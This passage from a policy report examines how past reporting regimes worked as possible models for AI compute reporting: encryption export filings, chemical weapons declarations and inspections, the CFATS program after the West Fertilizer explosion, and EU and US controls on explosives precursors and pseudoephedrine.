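| Six-monthly sales report | 334 | 8,000 | At least 30 times a month |
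| Notice 15 days before shipment | 250 | 50 | Every notice |
| Open-source notice | 230 | 38 | Not tracked |
| Notice of a longer key | 8 | 2.5 | Not tracked |

The sales reports accounted for about 99% of the exporters' work. At 30 uses a month, each use by the NSA took up to 22 hours of that work. The short notices filed before shipment took ten minutes each, and the NSA read all of them. (The NSA said it used these notices about 40 times a month, but 250 notices a year is only about 21 a month.) If these figures are even roughly right, the NSA got much more use from each hour exporters spent on the notices than from each hour they spent on the sales reports.

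These are the NSA's own estimates, and the agency had reason to make the filings sound valuable because it wanted them to continue. Commerce gave no example of a decision that a filing had changed. It also noted that customs already collected much of the same sales data immediately on export, while the six-monthly reports could arrive eight months later. The NSA found the customs data too vague for national security purposes, and customs had no record of software sent over the internet.

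The paperwork that remained after the move from licenses to reports also did not shrink. In 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration expected the reports and notices to take 692 hours a year. The estimate was 4,507 hours by 2006, according to the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2006), and 8,090 by 2009. Much of the rise came from more realistic estimates of how long a sales report takes. The 2000 estimate allowed four hours and the 2009 estimate allowed 20, partly because large exporters said listing thousands of sales could take 80 hours. At four hours per sales report, the 2009 total would have been about 1,690 hours.

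In 2010, the Commerce Department sharply cut back the sales reports it required from exporters, which the NSA had described as very useful. It expected the number of reports to fall from 400 a year to fewer than 100. Either the NSA could manage without most of them, or the government had decided that saving exporters' time mattered more than the information the reports provided.

Later figures are much less trustworthy. Before the 2021 cuts, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions and Exclusions* estimated 750 product reports and 230 open-source notices a year. Cuts of 60% and 80% should have reduced these to about 300 and 46, but the bureau's *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations* (2025) lists 750 and 235. It also lists 360 company registrations a year, although Commerce had abolished them nine years earlier. The earlier document gives the government's annual cost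 of handling encryption filings as $59,200, exactly the 2009 total. Staff probably copied old numbers from one form to the next. The NSA may well keep better records, but Commerce doesn't seem to have published a reliable count of the filings it receives since the cuts.

### How developers responded

Some people ignored the rules. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

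Others exported encryption code lawfully by printing it. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of a new version of PGP as a set of books with more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled an international edition. The government could not stop the books and received no filing about them, although it controlled the export of the same code on disk.

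Companies and open-source projects also moved encryption work outside the United States. In 1999, RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption firm, began selling strong encryption from an Australian subsidiary, where it had hired two programmers who had already written a free encryption library. The open-source operating system OpenBSD did its encryption work in Canada. Debian, a popular version of Linux, kept its encryption packages on servers outside the United States. Because this work required no American license, the controls reduced both what the government could learn from its licensing files and what it could block.

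A company that stayed could change the product it exported. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. The international edition of Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys, but Lotus encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could recover them and would have to search only the other 40. In *Privacy on the Line* (1998), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and the mathematician Susan Landau argue that the controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, because many companies did not want to build and support two versions.

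Foreign companies meanwhile sold their own encryption products. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 such products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in late 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Industry took such counts as proof that the controls were causing American companies to lose the market to foreign competitors. There were enough foreign products to give a determined buyer a choice, but the whole market was growing fast, and the survey couldn't show how many of the products would have existed without the controls.

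*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), by Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar, repeated the exercise and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The two surveys used different methods, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't mean that foreign development shrank. Nearly two-thirds of the products were still foreign 16 years after the United States had relaxed its rules, which makes it harder to blame the controls for all foreign competition. Both surveys suggest that a government could learn little about most of the world's encryption products from American filings.

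Behavior changed again when reporting became easy and officials stopped refusing permission. Debian moved its encryption packages into its main archive in 2002 and began notifying Commerce. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, set up a procedure for emailing these notices. The theory predicts this response when disclosure no longer has unpleasant consequences. But both are organized groups with access to legal advice. Commerce wrote in 2009 that it did not know how much of the public encryption code was covered by the notices it received, and that it could search the internet for the code if the notices stopped.

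### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. When he asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a license, it said he did. He sued in 1995, and a federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a system in which people need official permission before they speak. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not effectively review their decisions.

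That ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and Commerce then issued the 2000 rules, which let people publish open-source code after sending an email. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that he could print the code in his textbook without a license but needed one to post it online. He sued and lost in the district court. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government had changed the licensing rules by then, so the appeals court sent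 the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules and did not decide whether the old ones had been lawful.

Both men might have avoided years of litigation by quietly posting their code, as many others did. Instead, they asked for permission, which identified them to the government, and were refused. The system therefore penalized the people most willing to tell officials what they were doing.

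Neither court settled whether a government may require a notice from someone who publishes code. A notice is easier to defend than a license because an official can't use it to block publication. It still burdens speech a little, especially for an author who wants to stay anonymous. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the end of the notice requirement for most open-source code a "subtle but important win for free speech".

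### How well the system informed the government

The filings covered large American producers well and almost everyone else poorly. In 2009, the Commerce Department had anecdotal evidence that many small firms did not comply because they did not know about the rules. This matters because a small firm's encryption can be as strong as a large one's. Under the 2010 rules, a shop or distributor could rely on the producer's filing, so the government received a list of products but not of everyone who sold them. The duty to file applied only to exports, so a company that sold only to Americans had nothing to report.

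The accuracy of what companies reported is harder to judge. Commerce was not auditing the reports in 2009, and a company registering in 2010 could answer most questions by explaining that it was unsure. But companies had little reason to lie about a product that officials would almost certainly let them export, and the NSA could buy a retail copy and test it. Companies must have been more tempted to slant their descriptions before 2000, when an honest answer could lead officials to refuse the export.

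The government received the information later as the rules loosened. In 2000, it saw the specifications at least 30 days before most sales. Under the 2010 rules, a company could start selling a less sensitive product on 2 January and not list it until 1 February of the following year, almost 13 months later. That delay would not harm a general survey of the market, but it would make the information useless to an analyst who wanted to know what was going into a foreign network that month.

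Usability probably improved most. The early filings came in writing or by fax. In 2009, the NSA was spending 115 hours a month on administration, such as sorting and reformatting the filings so that its analysts could search them. From 2010, every company had to submit the yearly report in one standard file format, which should have removed much of that work. The reports are still hard to use for studying the current market. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies are supposed to list each product only once, in the report for the year they classify it, so an analyst can see which products were new in 2023 but not which ones companies were still selling in 2026.

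### Limits of a single history

The United States loosened its controls while the internet was spreading, online shopping was creating demand for encryption, Congress was considering bills to free exports, and the courts were hearing the Bernstein and Junger cases. Any of these could have changed how developers behaved. We can't observe what would have happened if the United States had kept its licenses after 2000, and comparing it with other countries would be difficult because many of them coordinated their controls with it. Debian's decision to move its encryption packages to the United States therefore fits the theory but can't show how large the effect was across the industry.

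The public also can't see most of the benefits. An NSA analyst may have used a sales report to read a hostile government's messages, which would have been well worth 8,000 hours of paperwork, but the public record would look much the same if that had never happened.

Encryption software was also unusually easy to move. A few volunteers with a scanner could get PGP across the Atlantic, but a large training run is much harder to move or hide. AI chips, which also need export licenses for some destinations, are physical goods that customs officers can count. Once someone has trained a model, however, its weights are a file, which is about as easy to copy abroad as encryption software was.

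## Chemical declarations checked against inspections and accidents

Governments have checked chemical filings more thoroughly than the Commerce Department checked its encryption reports. Inspectors visit some of the sites, and two countries often report the same shipment. A 2013 explosion in Texas also revealed that a fertilizer business had never filed with the federal program meant to cover it.

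Chemicals pose a similar problem to AI. Many that could go into a weapon also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments let companies keep making them and try to find out who has them.

### What countries declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. Companies file with an office of their own government, which combines the figures and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. In Britain the office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives Parliament an account of the office's declarations, inspections and licensing.

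The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, with stricter checks for the riskier ones. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes Schedule 1 chemicals as those that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have very few other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Members must also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals, most of which are not on any schedule. These plants matter because of what their equipment could make, and a compute threshold for AI follows a similar logic.

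Plants must declare chemicals at lower quantities than those at which they can be routinely inspected. UK government guidance (2025) puts the yearly threshold for declaring a Schedule 2 chemical at 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and says OPCW inspections start at ten times those amounts. A plant that uses 3 tonnes of a chemical in the 1-tonne group therefore files a declaration but gets no routine inspection, while one that uses 12 tonnes can expect both. If the second plant cut its use to 9 tonnes to avoid inspection, it would still have to file a declaration, whereas a single threshold for both would have let it drop out of the records too.

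Members must also submit plans for Schedule 1 sites about three months before the year begins and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites two months before. Reports on what all the sites did are due three months after the year ends, so the OPCW can compare a plant's plans with its results.

The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declared sites in 80 countries at the end of 2024. The last column is the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number inspected that year.

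| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit every site once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

Many declarations arrive late. The reports on 2025 were due on 31 March 2026, and 72 countries met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For the reports on 2024, 76 countries filed on time, and the total had reached 101 a year later. Belgium missed that 2025 deadline by one day and Kuwait by 364 days.

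The other 92 members filed nothing about 2024. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, but the OPCW can't tell that from their silence. Eleven other countries removed the doubt by filing a "nil declaration", which states that they had no relevant activity. An AI law could require the same from, say, every company that rents more than a certain number of chips. The form would take minutes to complete, and officials would have a reason to call any company that didn't file one.

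### What inspectors find at declared sites

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in the first two years of the pandemic and has only partly recovered. Inspectors made 200 visits in 2024 and 200 across 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 program.

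In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved questions about whether a site complies with the treaty. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 of the 200, however, inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Three more inspections were of sites that didn't qualify for inspection but appeared to because of errors in the declarations.

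Inspectors wanted improvements to the declarations of more than half the sites they inspected, although none of the sites appeared to be hiding a weapons program. The owners of these sites had identified themselves and knew that inspectors might come. The share may not hold for all 5,072 sites, since inspectors visit Schedule 1 and 2 sites much more often than the rest. The finding still suggests that a regulator should expect many incomplete AI filings from companies that are trying to comply, and should be slow to treat a gap as evidence of bad faith.

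Even at declared sites, inspectors took and analyzed samples on only six of the 200 visits in 2024. A more serious limit is that the OPCW chooses routine visits from the list of declared sites, so a plant that was never declared cannot be selected. Doubling the number of visits would make the declarations more accurate but would reveal almost no undeclared plants.

The treaty lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a place in another member's territory, including an undeclared site, where it suspects a violation. No country had requested one by the end of 2024. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If AI regulators can inspect an unregistered data center only after a formal accusation, they may seldom use that power either.

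### When two countries report the same shipment

Exporting and importing countries both report trade in the listed chemicals, so the OPCW has two figures for the same trade. It received declarations of 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members in 2023. Of these, 807 were above the threshold for declaration, and the two countries' figures differed for 567 of those (70%). The discrepancies involved 89 countries.

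The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers (71%) in 2019 and similar rates in earlier years.

The OPCW (2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. Country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Country B, but B declares imports of only 20 tonnes, a discrepancy of 35 tonnes. A also exported 11 tonnes of a second chemical, which the rules allow it to declare as "<30 tonnes", while B declares 32 tonnes. From those entries, the OPCW can tell only that the gap is between 2 and 32 tonnes. Rounding off small amounts saves work and protects business secrets, but it makes the figures harder to compare.

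The figures can differ for many innocent reasons. A cargo that leaves port on 20 December and arrives on 9 January will appear in the exporter's figures for the old year and the importer's for the new one. A cargo may pass through a third country that the exporter records as the destination. One government may rely on customs records, which often group several chemicals under one code, while another asks companies directly and misses those that don't know they have to answer. The World Trade Organization notes that members of the Convention have adopted guidance to make their methods more alike. The discrepancies continued, and in its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) the OPCW asked governments how they collected the data. The OPCW (2022) has since added advice on resolving discrepancies to its declarations handbook.

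A 70% rate means that in 70% of cases at least one figure is wrong or measures something different. The comparison can't identify which, so the rate isn't the share of declarations that are false. Matching figures can also be wrong, because both companies may have copied the same mistaken invoice.

The high rate of discrepancies mainly makes the check less useful for catching crime. If someone diverted 35 tonnes of a chemical in transit, officials would have to pick out that discrepancy from hundreds of others caused by shipping dates and customs codes. Investigators faced much the same problem with reports from Takáts's overcautious banks.

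The results are far better for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. Countries declared 29 transfers in 2023. The sending and receiving countries had both notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country reported the other. These transfers are rare, and countries normally have to notify the OPCW of each one at least 30 days beforehand, so the two countries' reports are compared on single events instead of yearly totals. This is encouraging for notices of frontier training runs, which are also few and easy to date. Shipments of AI chips look more like the Schedule 3 trade, with many sellers, middlemen and borders.

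Cross-matching can also identify countries that didn't file. The declarations about 2023 named 124 members as senders or receivers of Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 members filed a declaration during 2024, when those reports were due. So at least 22 countries traded in these chemicals, according to their partners, without filing anything that year. Some may have bought too little to have to declare it. But the OPCW has their names and knows roughly what they bought, which it would never have learned from routine inspections. Seven members also reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside the treaty, so the filings provide some information about non-members too.

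### Syria's declaration

Most of these errors come from governments with little to hide. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve agent attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of American military strikes. It declared a chemical weapons program with 27 production facilities. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and the OPCW later confirmed that all of the chemicals and all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

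Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. In 2014, a team from the OPCW began comparing it with site visits, samples, interviews and documents, and it raised 26 issues with the Syrian government. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, a substantial number of munitions and work on six chemical warfare agents. By the time President Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024, only seven of the 26 had been resolved.

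The inspectors were therefore quite good at showing that the declaration was wrong, but they could not establish how much was missing. In November 2018, they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research center in Barzah, near Damascus. They returned repeatedly and exchanged letters with the government, but six years later they still had no explanation sufficient to close the matter. Coglianese and colleagues' point that it is very hard to prove a response incomplete applies especially strongly here, because even with a positive sample the inspectors didn't know what else to look for.

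Penalties didn't help much. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights after it missed a 90-day deadline to correct its declaration. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the government responded by obstructing inspectors further, including by refusing a visa and ignoring requests. In the reporting inequality, the government's penalty F, losing a vote in The Hague, was small next to s, the harm it faced from disclosure, because a full declaration could have exposed officials to prosecution for killing civilians.

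Much more came out after the Syrian government fell. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the organization now has information on more than 100 others that may have been connected with them. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might require a declaration. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that the rockets included the type used at Ghouta. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* quotes a French warning to the UN Security Council that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden program.

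The new authorities had much less reason to conceal the program, because it had been their enemy's. They handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, puts the total at around 100,000 by October. In July the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision, sponsored by 66 members, on restoring Syria's suspended rights (Libnanews, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). In August the organization's teams verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first such destruction since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

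People who had worked in the program were an especially valuable source of information. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit safely until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from the cylinders, and the officials opened an investigation. The tip lost much of its value during the five-month wait, even though the government was cooperative. Digital logs from an AI training run would be much easier to destroy than metal cylinders.

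Syria's case shows how misleading a high completion rate can be, although it is an extreme one, and a government concealing nerve gas is more serious than an AI company leaving a test result out of a report. In July 2023, the OPCW verified the destruction of the world's last declared stockpile, bringing the total to 100% of about 70,000 tonnes. That figure excluded Syria's hidden bombs because Syria had not declared them.

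### West Fertilizer and the Top-Screen

A separate US system to protect chemicals from terrorists, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), took effect in 2007. The Department of Homeland Security ran it, later through its agency CISA. CFATS covered sites that held chemicals, unlike registers of precursor sales, which record purchases.

The department had no master list of sites, so it required them to report themselves. It published a list of about 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity. Anyone who acquired that quantity had 60 days to complete a Top-Screen, an online questionnaire about the site and its chemicals. Officials used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk. If it was, the owner had to prepare a security plan and accept inspections. The department told most sites that they had no further duties. By 2015 about 37,000 sites had filed,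 and the department had classified about 2,900 of them as high-risk.

West Fertilizer, a small farm supplier in West, Texas, had not filed. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at its warehouse, and about 20 minutes later the ammonium nitrate fertilizer inside exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

West Fertilizer had reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, 270 times the threshold for filing a Top-Screen, to state and local authorities under a US emergency planning law that requires businesses to send them a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals. The company had also filed a plan with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covering its ammonia, a different chemical. But no rule required the state or the EPA to pass this information to Homeland Security. Bennie Thompson, a senior member of the House committee that oversees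 the department, said the department "did not even know the plant existed until it blew up".

The company had reported its 270 tons of fertilizer to the state, so ignorance or neglect of the federal rule is a more likely explanation than evasion. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, but officials first had to order a site to comply, which they couldn't do if they didn't know about it. The usual economic model, in which companies weigh penalties against the cost of complying, is of little use here, and a letter explaining the rule would probably have worked better than a larger fine.

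A Top-Screen might not have prevented the explosion. CFATS was a security program meant to guard against theft and attack, and enforcing fire safety was not its inspectors' job. The local authorities did have the inventory, but the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the firefighters were not adequately trained for a fire involving this fertilizer. The West explosion is strong evidence that the federal program's coverage had a gap, but it is weaker evidence that closing the gap would have saved the 15 people who died.

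The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for other missing sites. It reported in 2014 that more than 1,300 facilities had told the Department of Homeland Security they held ammonium nitrate, but that state records listed additional facilities. Some of these were not required to report to the department, and others may have failed to report when they should have. The GAO concluded that nobody knew the national total, because agencies used different thresholds and exemptions and did not routinely share their lists.

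Homeland Security then compared its files with those of the EPA and several states. By July 2015 it had identified about 1,000 more facilities that should have reported, equal to about 3% of the sites that had filed, and it contacted them. The 1,000 is a minimum, because the comparison could find only sites that had filed with another agency.

Sites with toxic chemicals had to estimate how far a dangerous cloud might spread if the chemicals escaped. In 2015 the GAO found that about 44% of some 6,400 such sites had probably reported the wrong distance, which the department used to decide which sites were high-risk. The department later stopped asking for the distance and calculated it from simpler answers. Asking companies for facts they can look up, and having officials do the calculation, should also work for training compute. Saltmarsh would report the number of chips, their average use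 and the dates, and the regulator would calculate the FLOP the same way for every company.

In 2018, five years after the explosion, the GAO asked officials from 15 local emergency planning committees whether they could see the CFATS data in the department's online system, and officials from 13 said they could not. The federal program was collecting details about dangerous sites that most of these planners could not use. Information had also failed to flow the other way in 2013, when the state had not told the program about West Fertilizer.

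### After the program lapsed

Congress had authorized CFATS only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. CISA could no longer require sites to file Top-Screens or follow their security plans, and it stopped inspecting the sites.

Officials said that before the program lapsed, CISA inspected about 160 sites a month and found a security gap at more than a third of them. Each month it also checked the names of about 9,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals or sensitive parts of a site against the government's list of known and suspected terrorists. Without the Top-Screens, it could not tell which businesses had newly acquired dangerous chemicals or which had got rid of them. CISA had reason to stress the program's value because it wanted Congress to renew it,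 but the loss of new filings follows directly from the lapse. The agency still offered voluntary help through a program called ChemLock, which is likely to attract companies that already take security seriously.

The old files also remained a liability. In January 2024, months after the government had lost the power to keep them up to date, hackers broke into the online system that held the Top-Screens, security plans and personal details from the vetting program. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it warned companies that the hackers might have seen it. The breach shows that Anderljung and colleagues' worry about a government file on AI developers is a practical one.

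By mid-2025 Congress had still not restored the authority. If that is still true in late 2026, the federal list of chemical sites is more than three years old, and a new plant like West Fertilizer would not have to file a Top-Screen.

### Finding the filings that are missing

Inspections, cross-matching and accidents reveal different kinds of missing information. Inspectors at a declared site find errors and omissions in its owner's filing, and sometimes traces of something larger, as in Syria. Cross-matching lists is much better at finding companies that didn't file at all. It is also cheap because it uses records that governments already have, and it has found about 1,000 chemical sites.

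Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many sites are on neither. Suppose a state list has 600 sites, a federal list has 400, and 300 sites are on both. The federal list then includes half of the sites on the state list. If it also includes half of the sites missing from the state list, there are about 800 sites in total. The two lists together contain 700, so about 100 sites are on neither.

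The estimate assumes that filing with one government makes a site no more likely to file with the other. That is doubtful, because a company careful enough to file with one tends to file with both. If so, the overlap between the two lists is larger than chance would produce, and more than 100 sites are missing. For the same reason, an AI regulator would learn more by comparing developers' filings with chip sellers' or power companies' records than with another form the same developers filled in. Outside checks on AI companies' reports have mostly examined companies that were already well known, so they resemble inspections of declared sites.

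Accidents can expose a site that appears on no list, but they are a poor way to measure coverage. They reveal one site at a time and miss any unregistered site where nothing has gone badly wrong. The West explosion improved the federal list more by prompting officials to compare their records than by revealing a single site. That comparison took two years, and officials could have started it in 2007.

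## Natural experiments: what people do when a reporting rule changes

Inspections and accidents can reveal what is missing from a government's files, but they don't show how people would have behaved under a different rule. To learn that, researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule changed on a known date or differed between places while much else stayed the same. AI reporting rules are too new to provide a good one. Changes to older rules, on chemicals used to make explosives in Europe and on cold medicine and company mergers in the United States, provide some evidence of how people respond.

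### Explosives chemicals in Europe

Some disinfectants, fuels and pesticides contain chemicals that can also go into a homemade bomb. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013* (2013) set common rules for these "explosives precursors", which applied from September 2014. The public could no longer buy seven of them above certain concentrations, but a country could license individual buyers or, for three of the seven, let anyone buy as long as the seller recorded the sale. EU law called the second option registration, although sellers, rather than the government, kept the register.

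By February 2018, 12 countries had banned all seven chemicals for the public, eight required licenses for all seven, and eight mixed the approaches. Six countries used sales registers. Neighboring countries therefore had different rules for the same chemicals in the same years. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) compared the results using national authorities' own assessments, surveys, interviews and a public consultation.

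Licensing cut the number of buyers to almost zero. People across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licenses since the rules began, and authorities had granted fewer than 500. Even the countries with the most demand averaged under 150 applications a year. Some people probably gave up because of the fee (€12 to €45 in most licensing countries) and the wait of up to three months, while others switched to weaker products that needed no license. Authorities in licensing countries said they now had a better idea of who held the chemicals and why.

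Countries' approval rates for license applications ranged from 1% to 86%. Some countries granted licenses by default, while others refused them by default. An applicant's chances could therefore depend heavily on the country, even though all of the countries were supposed to be applying the same law.

The sales registers worked badly. Investigators reportedly found that, in many cases, attackers had bought chemicals in several places and given their real names each time. Someone planning a suicide attack has little reason to give a false name for a register that police will read after the attack. Most of the countries with registers had no system for checking them, and inspections were sporadic. One country made more than 250 checks and found violations in over a quarter of them.

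The Commission therefore proposed ending the registration option and keeping licenses, which let officials check a buyer's background before the sale. It also wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by setting up in countries with looser rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) gives similar reasons: the old mixture of rules obstructed trade and had not adequately kept the chemicals from criminals. It made a ban the general rule, with licensing as the only exception a country could choose. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/98*, the new regulation replaced the old law in early 2021.

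Sellers also had to report suspicious purchases, whatever rule their country had chosen. In 2015, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop an attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The suspect had reportedly given a false name, so a sales register would not have identified them.

Authorities said that the number of these reports had risen, but the Commission had no reliable total for the EU. Its best figure was from one country of 5 million people, which had recorded close to 150 reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances in about three and a half years. Most came from public authorities and the police, although the duty to report was on businesses. At the same rate per person, the whole EU would have produced about 4,500 reports a year. The Commission put businesses' annual reporting costs at €232 million, which would be roughly €50,000 per report.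 That is hard to believe, and the cost estimate is more likely to be wrong than the estimate of reports, since only 24 of the 273 businesses and associations surveyed for the evaluation replied.

Buyers also found ways around the rules. Some varied the timing, size and method of their purchases to avoid attention, and some falsely claimed to need the chemicals for work. The attackers in one case used only products too weak to be restricted. One country reported at least six cases of people coming from stricter countries to buy chemicals. Police caught those six because the purchases looked suspicious, so the true number could be much higher.

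This movement across borders is also the main problem with the comparison. If a bomber from a country with a ban shops in a country with a register, the ban looks more effective than it is and the register looks worse. Countries also chose their own rules, perhaps partly according to how threatened they felt. The evaluation had no sales figures by country with which to measure how much each rule reduced purchases. The case against the registers rests mostly on investigators' accounts of particular attacks. Those accounts explain persuasively why a log that nobody reads can't prevent an attack, but they provide little evidence about a register that officials check every week.

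The Commission considered a national register of businesses that make or sell the chemicals, as part of a stricter package that most of the officials and companies it consulted thought too burdensome. Without a register, it had to estimate the number of sellers from general business statistics. Draft EU rules on drug ingredients, which two European Parliament committees backed in November 2026, would by contrast require suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals to register above certain quantities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Researchers' proposals for AI are much closer to a register of suppliers than to a log of customers.

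### Cold medicine in the United States

Pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, is also the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in small American labs. States began restricting sales in 2004. A 2006 federal law set daily and monthly limits on how much each customer could buy, and required sellers to keep the medicine behind the counter and record every sale.

The GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) used police records of "lab incidents", meaning seizures of labs, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* lists the national totals.

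| Year | Lab incidents | Rules on sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,131 | Before most state limits |
| 2004 | 24,155 | States begin restricting sales |
| 2007 | 6,951 | Federal limits and sales logs in force |
| 2010 | 15,314 | Same, with electronic tracking in some states |
| 2011 | 13,530 | Same |

Incidents fell by 71% in the three years after the 2004 peak, then more than doubled in the next three. The GAO attributed the rebound mainly to a simpler way of making the drug in small batches and to "smurfing", in which an organizer recruits people to each buy the legal amount at several stores and pool their purchases.

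Paper logs were easy to defeat because one store couldn't see another's. Several states therefore adopted electronic systems that linked the logs and blocked any sale that would put the customer over the limit. In Texas alone, the main system stopped the sale of about 82,000 boxes, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). But an official of an association of drug investigators told the publication that the people still trying to buy too much were those who didn't know about the system. Because the system adds up purchases by person, it doesn't block a smurfing group, whose organizer spreads the purchases over enough people to keep each one under the limit.

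Oregon began requiring a doctor's prescription instead in 2006, and Mississippi did the same in 2010. Lab incidents then fell in both states, and the GAO concluded that the requirement "appears to have contributed" to the reductions. The GAO also examined the three states that had used electronic tracking longest, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, and found that tracking had not reduced incidents, though it did help police investigate suspects and find labs.

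Oregon's law took effect while incidents were already falling across the country, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. The GAO used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the new rule. In an invented example, Oregon's rate falls from 10 incidents per 100,000 people to 2 while the rate in similar states falls from 10 to 5, so the law's estimated effect is a drop of 3 rather than 8. This works only if Oregon's rate would have changed by the same amount as the other states' without the law. The GAO couldn't use this method for Mississippi because it had too little data from after the change.

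A bigger problem is that the number of lab incidents depends on police work as well as drug-making. If electronic logs lead police to more labs, a state that adopts them could report more incidents even while the number of labs is falling. The GAO's finding that tracking didn't reduce incidents is therefore weaker evidence against tracking than it seems. Judging an AI reporting law by the number of incidents on file would have the same problem. The simpler production method also distorts the count, because many small labs produce more incidents than one large lab making the same amount. The Tennessee Comptroller also warned in 2013 that the laws were too recent, and the crime and drug data too limited, to support firm conclusions about any of them.

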